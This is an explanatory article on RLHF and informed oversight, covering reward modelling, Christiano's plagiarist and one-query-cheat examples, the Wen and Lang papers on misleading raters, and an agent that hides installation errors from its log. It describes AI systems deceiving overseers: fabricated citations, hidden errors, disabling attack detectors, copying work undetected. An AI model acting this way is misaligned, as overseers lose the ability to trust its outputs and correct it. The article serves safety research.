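# Informed oversight of AI outputs and the faithfulness of AI explanations under human feedback

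## How human feedback trains a model, and what the rater sees

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it to build Claude. The method is appealing because most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer.

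The method rewards whatever people approve of, and people can approve of an answer without knowing what the system knew when it produced it. Informed oversight is a stricter standard: a person can safely approve an output if the person knows everything the system knew when producing it and judges that knowledge correctly. An explanation from the system might seem to supply the missing knowledge. But the training that shapes the answers can shape the explanations too, so the central question is whether explanations trained or judged by human approval can give an overseer the real reasons for an output. (The overseer is the person, or the person with AI help, who judges the outputs and so sets the reward.)

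### Turning comparisons into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks that have no score, where a person can recognize the right behavior but cannot specify it. Having people supply every reward was impractical because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and marked the better one. The researchers fitted a neural network to those choices and used its predictions as the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

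OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe, which became standard. It starts from a pretrained language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of web text. Such a network continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany (an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). OpenAI therefore hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained its GPT-3 model further on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers.

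A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, so sampling repeatedly from the same prompt gives different answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of these answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise preferences.

The reward model learns from these pairs. It is itself a language model, with its last layer removed and a new one in its place that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer together. To connect rewards with choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

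P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y₁ and y₂ are two answers to the same prompt, and r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If 90% of raters prefer y₁, the odds are nine to one, and the fitted gap r₁ − r₂ is ln 9, or about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

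Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. A pair that the model ranks as the rater did, with a gap of 2.2, contributes about 0.1 to this loss. The same gap in the wrong direction contributes about 2.3, so pairs where the reward model disagrees with the rater have the most influence on training.

The formula fixes only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no predicted choice, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's textbook, describes another consequence for rewards that are a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and politeness. If the two answers in every pair are equally polite, the comparisons give no information about how much politeness should count.

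The size of the gap also depends on what the researchers assume about the raters. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater picks at random, in which case the same 90% vote implies a gap of ln 17, about 2.8. The reward is thus inferred from raters' choices using a simple model of how they choose.

The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested correctly predicted about 72% of the preferences of contractors whose data they had been trained on, and about 70% of those of other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These figures measure how well the models predicted the contractors' choices, including any mistaken ones.

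### The training objective

In the last stage, OpenAI took about 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. The language model answered them, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores. In its usual form the objective is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The prompt x comes from the training set, and the answer y comes from π, the language model in training, which researchers call the policy. E stands for the average over prompts and answers, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the policy for differing from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In practice, researchers estimate this by sampling an answer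 from the policy and subtracting its log probability under the frozen copy from its log probability under the policy. The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the frozen copy.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a policy optimized too strongly for reward produces answers that score well only through faults in the reward model. They also tried a third term, γ times the average log-probability of ordinary pretraining text, after noticing that RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language benchmarks.

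Lambert derives what the objective would produce if training reached its optimum exactly. Each answer's probability would be its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer in the pair with the gap of ln 9. With β = 1, the trained model would give the preferred answer nine times as often as the other, the same ratio as the raters' votes. With β = 0.1, the ratio would be 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion to one. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but a small β can still make a model almost always give the answer that a majority of raters preferred.

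Researchers write the instructions for the raters. Contractors write the example answers, rank the sampled ones, and later compare the finished model with its rivals. During reinforcement learning, the reward model replaces the contractors, and no person needs to read the answers it scores. OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the largest model it scored had 175 billion. A developer can bring people back in by collecting new comparisons of the newest model's answers and repeating the last two stages. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons during training kept their systems from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues also collected some comparisons this way, but most of theirs came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

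### What the rater sees

A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. It can also lose how strong the preference was. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters marked their choice on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which answer was better. What the rater could see when choosing therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that removes duplicate entries from a customer database. A rater judging the reply might have up to four things to go on.

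**The output** is the reply itself, in this case the program. Ordinary comparisons cover the output and often little else. The rater reads a prompt and two or more replies. Usually the rater did not write the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors could have misjudged what the user wanted.

**The consequences** are what happens once somebody acts on the output. For example, the program might delete a customer who shares a name with another. In an ordinary comparison, the rater can judge consequences only as far as they can foresee them from the text. Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI had its contractors mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because answering required too much speculation about how people would use the output. It asked instead about things visible in the output itself, such as violent content.

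Video clips show some consequences, but only those within the camera's view. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) recounts an experiment in which people judged flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the raters could not tell this apart from reaching for it. Researchers use the term partial observability for situations where the rater sees only part of what determines how good an output is.

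**An explanation written for the reader** might be a paragraph below the program that describes how the program identifies duplicate entries. In ordinary comparisons, raters judge this paragraph as part of the reply. The reward model gives the whole reply one score, so a clear and convincing explanation can raise the score of the program above it. Raters do not separately score whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process that produced the output.

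**The chain of thought** is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A language model generates each token from all the tokens before it, so this text can influence the answer, unlike a paragraph added afterwards. In an ordinary comparison, the rater judges the chain of thought only if the developer shows it along with the answer.

Some developers have instead trained graders specifically on reasoning. According to Lambert, a process reward model scores each step in a chain of thought, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Its labels record whether each step is right, not whether the reasoning as a whole is on the right track. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was correct, so its training labels don't show when a right answer was reached through a bad step.

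None of the four is the network's computation, which involves a vast number of arithmetic operations on internal values for each new token. The rater sees none of these operations, and the standard reward model receives only the text of the prompt and the answer. A chain of thought is also text, which the network produces one token at a time by the same hidden arithmetic. Ouyang and colleagues met this limit when they tried to evaluate honesty. They reasoned that a test of honesty would compare a model's output with its "belief" about the correct output, but that nobody could infer such beliefs because "the model is a big black box". They instead measured whether the model's statements were true.

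### Graders that are not people

Developers have since automated much of the grading. For problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, a program can compare the model's answer with the known solution and issue the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model largely this way. In the final stage, according to Lambert, it also used reward models for general preferences alongside the checkable problems.

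When no program can check the answer, another AI model can compare answers. Anthropic first did this at scale with Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, and a language model is given a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and chooses the answer that fits them better. These choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, and one AI judgment less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he treats human judgments as noisy but not very biased, and AI judgments as consistent but prone to systematic errors. Leading developers do not publish how they mix the two, but Lambert reports that many in the industry still regard human data as a major advantage.

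Many recent systems grade with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and human raters can be several steps removed from the reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for grading long research reports. It rewards a rubric for ranking reports as human raters did, for having the right format, and for scoring well with an AI judge. Only the ranking component uses human comparisons directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the grader that applies the rubric learns to match the median score that several leading AI models give on each criterion. This training supervises the grader's scores but not the reasoning it writes alongside them, so a plausible reason is not evidence that it produced the score.

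An AI judge of this kind works from much the same material as a human rater, namely the prompt, the answer and some criteria, and has no more access to the computation behind the answer. Replacing the person makes judgments cheaper and more numerous but does not establish whether they are right. Casper and colleagues attribute the problem to training the reward model on human approval when the goal is answers that are in fact good. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the most troubling case, in which a system gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny even though it knows, in a broad sense of the word, that they are wrong. They expect supervision to get harder as systems become more capable relative to their overseers.

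The rater of the database program is already in a mild version of this position. The program looks tidy and the paragraph under it reads well, but whether it deserves the higher reward depends on how it handles two customers with the same name, and possibly on something the system learned about the database but left out of its reply.

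## The principle of informed oversight, and why a more capable overseer can still fail

Suppose the rater of the database program could find out everything the system had learned while writing it, including that two customers share a name. Approving the program would then be much safer, because the rater would know to check whether it deletes one of them. Informed oversight requires this kind of knowledge about every output, together with sound judgment. Shah and colleagues argue that informed oversight would be enough to rule out misalignment.

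The principle depends on what they mean by misalignment. In their definition, a system's behavior is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" (roughly, reasons inside the system or its training) that the designers would not endorse. With that definition, the principle becomes a short argument:

1. An output is misaligned only if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse.
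2. The overseer knows every intrinsic reason behind the output.
3. The overseer endorses the output, and never endorses an output that rests on a reason the designers would reject.
4. Therefore, the output is not misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If a bad reason had contributed to the output, the overseer would have known about it and refused to endorse the result. The remaining question is whether the premises could ever be true of a real person judging a real system.

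### Reasons inside the system and reasons outside it

An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or in the process that trained it. The system need not be able to put it into words. Researchers can sometimes train a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal values as input, to predict a factor that never appears in the system's output. Shah and colleagues count such a factor as something the system "knows".

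One of their cases is a biased loan decision. Automated loan systems have often rejected a disproportionate share of applications from minority groups. The intrinsic reason could be that some part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status, such as race. A bank employee reviewing one of these rejections might see that the file mentions a short credit history, which the applicant does have. The employee may well approve the rejection, because nothing in the file shows that the model would have accepted the same history from somebody else. An overseer who knew all the intrinsic reasons would know about the bias, even if the model had no way of describing it.

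An output can be bad for an extrinsic reason, meaning one that lies in the outside world. Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. An overseer who knew exactly what the system knew would have approved the joke, even though it was in terrible taste. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake rather than misalignment.

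They divide intrinsic reasons into faulty inputs to training, such as a badly chosen reward, and flawed "cognition", meaning the model's resulting beliefs and goals. The two often overlap. In one scenario, a developer trains a system to trade on the stock market, rewarding it for making money and penalizing it whenever somebody catches it insider trading, so undetected fraud earns a reward. This training might select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraudulent step. If an overseer asked about a trade, the system would give a sincere but false answer. The overseer would have to look at how the developer assigned rewards to find the real reason, which is why the definition includes the training process as well as the finished system.

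### Can the premises be true?

Because of the definition in the first premise, the principle does not cover harms that the AI system itself doesn't foresee. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that designs a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties, which are like those of ice-nine, the substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. An overseer who learned everything the system knew would still have had no warning. The same goes for an AI agent that burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

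These cases need other remedies. More capable systems make fewer mistakes, and developers can also keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, check its actions automatically before they take effect, or deploy it in stages. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already prevents most disasters of this kind. But they name scientific research and the military as the two areas where such a mistake is most plausible, so the example of the compound has practical relevance. The principle also doesn't cover users who deliberately ask for something harmful, or harms that come from many people, institutions and AI systems interacting, with no single system at fault.

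The line between a mistake and misalignment is less clear than it appears in the funeral example. Suppose the system had learned enough chemistry to work out that the compound was dangerous, but never did so. The definition leaves open whether the system could "in principle" have predicted the danger. If it could, an overseer who knows all the intrinsic reasons must also know everything that follows from what the system has learned, including what the system itself hasn't worked out. If it couldn't, a system can cause a disaster by failing to think something through, and perfect informed oversight would not prevent it.

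The second premise requires complete coverage of the system's reasons. An obvious way to get it is to ask the system. If a plan might have harmful side effects, for example, the overseer can tell the system to describe the main ones. Shah and colleagues observe that the system would then either answer honestly or decide to hide the side effects, and that this decision would appear in its cognition. This helps only an overseer who can inspect the cognition, because a well-made dishonest answer looks the same as an honest one to someone who reads only the answer.

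Asking a system for its reasons also fails when it cannot report them. Shah and colleagues compare such reasons to unconscious biases, which affect what a person says even though the person may be unable to articulate them. A system may also act on statistical patterns in a huge dataset, or on concepts that it learned from experience and that have no short description in ordinary language. The coverage premise includes all of these reasons, so it requires more than honesty, since a perfectly honest system could still leave the overseer uninformed.

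The third premise concerns the overseer's judgment, which can be poor even when the overseer is well informed. A loan officer who learns that race affected a decision might share the prejudice and approve the decision anyway. An overseer might also receive a complete account of the system's reasons but stop reading carefully halfway through. Shah and colleagues list several human biases that could distort ratings, including tendencies to agree with whatever one is asked and to favor answers that match one's own beliefs. Overseers could try to avoid situations in which these biases are extreme. Researchers could also model the biases and use the model to infer from a person's approvals what that person would have approved on reflection, but this requires knowing what the biases are.

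For these reasons, Shah and colleagues also set a more modest target, which they call amplified oversight. For a single input and output, the goal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind that output and could reflect without limit on the right decision. Nobody can reflect without limit, so this is an ideal for researchers to approximate, mainly by using AI systems to help the person.

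Even if overseers achieved informed oversight, one kind of misalignment would remain. Good judgments of individual outputs can fix a flawed reward that would otherwise teach a system to do the wrong thing. They don't necessarily fix a system that learned the wrong goal from correct rewards, because that goal may lead to the same behavior as the right one in every case the overseer examined and to different behavior elsewhere. Shah and colleagues regard informed oversight as tractable in principle, since the reasons an overseer looks for are properties of the model, but they say they do not know whether it will work in practice. They consider it possible that current methods such as RLHF are largely sufficient, and also possible that people cannot effectively oversee a superhuman system at all.

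### Why a smarter overseer seems like enough

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, concluded in a 2016 post that an overseer can be more capable than the system it judges and still reward the wrong thing. The post, *The informed oversight problem*, examines a natural response to an overseer who knows too little, which is to find one who knows more. That overseer could be an expert, or a person working with a team of AI assistants that together reason better than the system they are judging.

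In the informed oversight problem, agent A produces an output, y, and agent B, the overseer, gives that output a score, B(y), which A receives as its reward. The true value of the output is U(y). B wants to choose scores so that A, by trying to get the highest score, also does its best to produce an output of high true value.

jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a short encyclopedia entry by the researcher Jessica Taylor, gives a condition under which this works: B's score must be an "efficient" estimate of the true value relative to A. Roughly, A must be unable to predict B's errors. If e(y) is the amount by which B overrates y, then B(y) = U(y) + e(y), and the score that A expects for an output is

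E_A[ B(y) ] = E_A[ U(y) ] + E_A[ e(y) ]

where E_A is an average based on what A knows. If A expects the error to be zero for every output, the last term disappears, and the output with the highest expected score is also the one with the highest expected value. If A can tell that B will overrate some outputs, it can gain reward by choosing them.

The condition allows B to make large errors, which do no harm as long as A has no idea which way they go and so can't exploit them. Christiano expressed a similar standard by saying that a reward should capture our preferences as far as the agent can tell. He discussed how good an overseer has to be under the heading of "adequate oversight".

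If B has all of A's information and reasons better than A does, B seems certain to meet this standard. Whenever A could spot an error in B's scoring, B should be able to spot and correct it too. For example, when a chess grandmaster grades a beginner's moves, the beginner is very unlikely to find a move that looks good to the grandmaster but that the beginner knows is bad.

Chess is a favorable case, though, because everything that makes a move good or bad is on the board, so B can judge the move without knowing how the beginner came up with it. For many other outputs, the process that produced them affects whether they are good, or contains information about their quality that is very hard to recover afterwards. While choosing y, A may notice something about it that B has not noticed, even if B is better than A at nearly everything. Being more capable makes B more likely to have a given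 useful thought, but the condition above requires B to have every thought that would let A predict an error.

### The plagiarist

Christiano's main example is an agent that produces art. B wants original work and would give a low score to anything it knew to be copied. B also has excellent taste and has seen more paintings than A has.

Suppose A can make an original painting that deserves 7 out of 10, and B would give it 7. Or A can rework an obscure painting it saw in training. The result is beautiful, and B, who doesn't recognize the source, would give it 9, but it deserves 1 because it is plagiarized. In the notation above, the error e(y) is 0 for the original painting and 8 for the copy, and an agent that maximizes B's score will choose the copy.

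B can know more than A and still miss that a painting was copied. Even if B has seen the source, it has to think of comparing the two, and A may have mirrored the composition or changed the colors. A started with the source and made the changes, while B has only the finished picture and has to search through every painting that could have been the source and every way of disguising it. If copied paintings get higher scores, training will make copying more common, whether or not A intends to deceive anyone.

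B's task becomes easy if B can see which paintings A consulted. If A keeps its reference images in an external memory and looks them up as it works, B can check the lookups, find the source and compare the two pictures. But if training has stored properties of the source in the parameters of A's network, A may never look anything up. Christiano thought that overseers would need new techniques to extract information stored in that way.

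jessicat gives two further examples, in which a solution is easy to generate and hard to check. In one, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of its solution. The partial solution has a high value if it is consistent with some complete solution. B is smarter than A and can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions don't match A's, so B cannot tell whether A's part leads anywhere. (This needs a puzzle with many solutions, unlike the ones in newspapers.) In the other example, A produces pictures of cats, and B wants pictures that contain no hidden messages. B cannot detect the messages and has to give all the pictures the same score, so A has no incentive to leave the messages out.

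A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same entry on another website, points out that the two examples differ in how B might solve the problem. In the Sudoku example, A can prove that its answer is good by showing the rest of the solution, and B can reward it for doing so. No short proof exists that a cat picture contains no message. The only short proof A could give is that the picture is bad, by revealing the message, and an agent that has hidden a message has no reason to reveal it. Plagiarism is similar, because a plagiarist can show B the source, but an honest painter cannot rule out every possible source.

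The comment concludes that the overseer needs a way to elicit arguments against an output. One candidate is debate, in which a second AI system is rewarded for finding fault with the first. The alternative is to reward A itself for informative explanations, but Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* observes that this becomes a problem whenever a good explanation would lower the rating of A's output.

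### A cheat that takes one query

In the art example, a good image search might find most copied paintings, and a still more capable B might find nearly all of them. Christiano therefore also gave a toy model in which no realistic advantage in capability is enough for B to succeed.

The model uses an oracle, a black box that returns a fixed but random-looking answer to each question. The answers have no pattern, so the only way to learn about the oracle is to query it. jessicat gives a similar example with a hash function, a real-world approximation to such an oracle that is easy to compute and practically impossible to run backward. B wants a string that A picked at random, but A can instead hash a string of its own choosing. The result looks just as random, and B cannot tell the difference without knowing what A put in.

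Christiano's version attaches costs to the honest method, the cheat and the detection of the cheat. A has to produce an output for a string x, and the costs depend on the length of x, written |x|. With |x| = 20, they come to:

| What the agent does | Approximate number of strings or queries to try |
|---|---|
| A searches honestly for an output | 2^20, about a million |
| A cheats | 1 |
| B looks for evidence of the cheat, with only the output to go on | 2^160, about 1.5 × 10^48 |
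| B looks for evidence of the cheat, with a list of A's queries | 1 |

The honest search is long but feasible. By cheating, A can produce an output that B cannot distinguish from an honest one, with about a millionth of the work. To expose the cheating, B has to find the string that A used, and the output contains no clue about where to look.

Suppose B can make a billion times as many queries as the honest search requires. Its roughly 2^50 queries would cover less than one part in 10^33 of the 2^160 strings. If B gives honest and dishonest outputs the same score, A has no reason to do the extra work, and if A has any incentive to save computation, it does better by cheating. B therefore cannot reward the behavior it wants, even though it is far more capable than A by any ordinary measure.

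With a list of A's queries, B can easily repeat the query that A made, see that it leads to A's output, and give a low score. A modestly capable B with the list does better than an enormously powerful B without it. One line from the record of A's work gives B the understanding that informed oversight requires of the reasons behind the output, which a large advantage in capability did not provide.

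Unlike an oracle, which has no patterns by design, most real tasks have many. A plagiarized story may keep some of the original's phrasing, and a program with a hidden flaw may contain a suspicious function. So the model doesn't show how often overseers will fail. It does refute the claim that a sufficiently capable overseer can always judge an output well, at least for any level of capability that anyone could build.

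The model also makes the remedy look simpler than it is, because A's queries form a complete list and B knows exactly what each entry means. jessicat considered letting B see A's thought processes in general and noted that B would then have to understand something about A's mental architecture. Christiano later made a related point using the example of an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. An overseer could see every bit that crosses a network connection and learn almost nothing, because harmless and disastrous traffic can look the same. The overseer has to understand what the agent understands, even with a complete recording.

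Another possible remedy is deterrence. Even if B catches cheating only occasionally, a large enough penalty might still discourage it. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a solution that rests on two main assumptions. The overseer must be able to describe a set of possible advice that always includes at least one piece that would reveal the concealed information, and the agent must correctly understand how the modified reward works.

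In Christiano's toy model, the set of all 2^160 candidate strings contains the incriminating one, so the first assumption holds. But a string drawn at random has only one chance in 2^160 of being the right one. If cheating gains A one unit of reward, the penalty would have to exceed 2^160 units to make cheating a net loss on average. The overseer would also have to know the probability of detection to set the penalty. Saunders acknowledged that estimating this probability, and describing a suitable set of advice in more general cases, were unsolved problems.

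### Could the overseer reject what it doesn't understand?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, was not convinced that this was a problem. In an online discussion with Christiano, he asked why an overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. This would limit the agent to actions the overseer could understand, but developers could improve both later. If that was too restrictive, the agent could supply a rationale with each action, which the overseer could use as a hint when judging it.

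Christiano's main reply was that an overseer who rejects every action it cannot explain will reject some actions that lead to good results in practice, because finding out why they work can be very hard. He thought that regularities of this kind might be important to how people manage to act intelligently at all. Making the overseer more capable may not solve the problem, because by the time it understands these actions, the agent will have found more sophisticated ones that are good for reasons the overseer still cannot follow.

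In an interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject it. If they always reject such proposals, they permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them. Christiano worried about this partly because a developer whose agent may use only what its overseer understands would fall behind one who accepts whatever seems to work.

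Dai answered that the overseer didn't need to be able to state a reason. It could approve the action because it saw good results, and the agent's rationale could simply be that the action works and the overseer should look for itself. Christiano replied that this brings back the original problem, because if the overseer accepts "it worked, didn't it?", the agent may know something about why the action only looked good.

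The agent that defends a computer system illustrates the danger. Its owner rewards it when there seems to have been no attack, so it searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that none took place. It can do this by stopping attackers or by disabling the owner's means of detecting them. Both look equally good to the owner, who observes no attack in either case.

Rejecting whatever the overseer doesn't understand is also hard to put into practice. Any action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't, so Christiano doubted that actions could be sorted into the understood and the not understood. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid everything, while a looser version would allow actions that the overseer believes it understands. The looser version would let the copied painting through, because the painting didn't puzzle B and so B had no reason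 to reject it.

Christiano saw two difficulties with informed oversight. First, the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an agent optimizing for approval won't offer one. Second, an agent can learn from complicated regularities in its training data that a hint may be unable to convey.

Dai then tried a different standard, in which the overseer asks itself how much it would approve of the action if it had come up with the idea itself. It would sometimes approve actions with bad consequences that it didn't foresee, but it would have the same trouble if it made all the decisions on its own. Christiano thought the two situations were different because someone who works out a sophisticated plan usually finds it by understanding why it works. An overseer judging a plan from a powerful search doesn't have this protection. The search may have selected the plan because it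 looks good to the overseer, in which case the usual connection between looking good and being good no longer holds.

Dai made the good point in response that people also rely on what has worked in the past. Somebody with a faulty detector of network attacks might try many defenses, stumble on one that merely confuses the detector, and keep using it because the alarms have stopped. Christiano had already conceded that overseers need this kind of reasoning and that it carries the same risk. The difference between making a decision and approving one is then a matter of degree, and depends on how many options somebody has searched through and how well they understand the one they chose. The risk is high when a system searches through millions of options for the one with the highest score.

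After the discussion, Dai's rule of rejection remained a real option with a serious drawback, at least for tasks where the overseer can tell that it doesn't understand something. The rule gives no protection when the overseer wrongly thinks it understands. Christiano offered no method that would let an overseer approve the accelerator design safely. He agreed that he had been switching between two complaints: that a cautious overseer would make the agent uncompetitive, and that the obvious way of making it competitive would be unsafe.

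Dai also suggested that the agent's advantage might come from being trained on a great deal of data, while the overseer judges each new action with no memory of that data. Perhaps the overseer could have access to the data as well. Christiano agreed that this was a reason to think the problem might be solvable, but he didn't think it made the problem go away. An overseer who studies the same data is not guaranteed to extract everything that training has built into the agent.

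Christiano later said that by the end of 2016 he no longer thought informed oversight was the most serious problem. But in his later discussion with Dai, he still described it as a necessary part of iterated amplification, his proposal for training AI on hard problems by having people combine answers to easier ones. The proposal requires an overseer that is more capable than the agent in the sense that it knows every particular thing the agent knows, a demanding requirement that Christiano developed under the name of universality.

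## Human approval as a measure of quality

In RLHF, overseers know far less than Christiano's proposal requires. A rater with a few minutes per answer cannot learn all the information the system had, so developers train on the rater's approval, which is the rating they give, and hope that higher approval means higher quality. Quality is how good the output is regardless of its rating, such as whether an answer is true or a program works on inputs that nobody tried.

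In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three measures that developers can easily confuse. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, such as correctness judged by several experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict of one rater who is short of time. The training reward is the automatic score, usually from a reward model, and it tends to inherit the rater's mistakes. A policy that fools only the reward model does limited damage because people can recognize and reject its bad outputs, but a policy that also fools people is worse.

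### How a majority can reward a fabrication

Suppose raters compare two answers to a history question. One gives a figure and admits that it has no source. The other gives the same figure and cites a journal article that doesn't exist. Among the raters, 80% don't notice the fabrication, and they prefer the answer with the citation with probability 0.7. The other 20% do notice, and they prefer it with probability 0.05. Overall, the probability that a rater prefers the fabrication is

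0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the fitted reward for the fabrication exceeds the reward for the honest answer by ln(0.57 / 0.43), or about 0.28. The raters who checked the source rejected the fabrication 19 times out of 20, but they were outvoted. Hiring more raters of the same kind would only make the 0.57 estimate more precise. The honest answer would get the higher reward only if more than about 31% of raters noticed the fabrication.

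A gap of 0.28 is small, but optimization greatly increases its effect. Suppose the model is initially equally likely to give either answer. If training reached its optimum with β = 1, the model would fabricate a source 57% of the time, in line with the votes. With β = 0.1, it would do so 94% of the time. The average reward would rise, while the share of honest answers would fall from 50% to 6%. Even a model that initially fabricated sources in 1% of its answers would do so in 74% of them with β = 0.05.

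The example has only two possible answers, but a real policy can produce a huge number. Raters underestimate some and overestimate others, and training favors whichever score highest, including those that raters overestimate most. Wen and colleagues describe this as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once it is a target.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

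The people who judged the robotic hand in 2017 knew what they wanted it to do but misjudged whether it had done it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, attribute the evaluators' mistaken feedback to the belief that the hand had grasped the ball.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this situation. Let s be everything that happens while the AI system works, and let G(s) be the return, meaning its total true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation, O(s), such as a video or a log file. From this the rater forms a belief, B(s′ | O(s)), which assigns a probability to each sequence of events s′ that might have taken place. The return that the rater infers is the average over these possibilities:

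G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The sum runs over all possible s′. Lang and colleagues assume the rater's choices between two observations follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with inferred returns in place of true ones. If a given sequence of events always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant. It therefore trains the policy to maximize G_obs, even where this lowers G.

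In one published example, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer. The rater sees only a log of the agent's commands and their output. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. An empty log could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −10, and not trying 0, and that the installation succeeds half the time. A trusting rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so the rater estimates the return as 0.1 × (−10) = −1.

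| What the agent does | True average return | Average return the rater infers |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 4.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

RLHF would train this agent to hide errors. The incentive disappears if the rater thinks an empty log is at least 40% likely to be a hidden failure. In simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found that the agent switched from hiding installation errors to leaving them visible at exactly the point their theory predicted.

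They call this failure deceptive inflation and define it by splitting the rater's error into two parts. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero if there is no excess. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error is higher and it also looks better to the rater. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

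The other failure, overjustification, comes from raters who are too suspicious. Suppose another package installs silently, but the agent can print a long log that proves the installation worked. The installation is worth 10, and having to read the log subtracts 3. A rater who sees no log and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent installed anything infers a return of 1, compared with 7 when the log is printed. Training therefore favors printing the log, even though the silent installation has a true return of 10. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Formally, a policy overjustifies if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return.

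Their main theorem compares the policy that is best by G_obs, which RLHF favors, with the policy that is best by G. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the policy that RLHF favors must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because, for any policy, the average inferred return minus the average true return equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The policy that RLHF favors has a higher inferred return and a lower true return than the policy that is best by G, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

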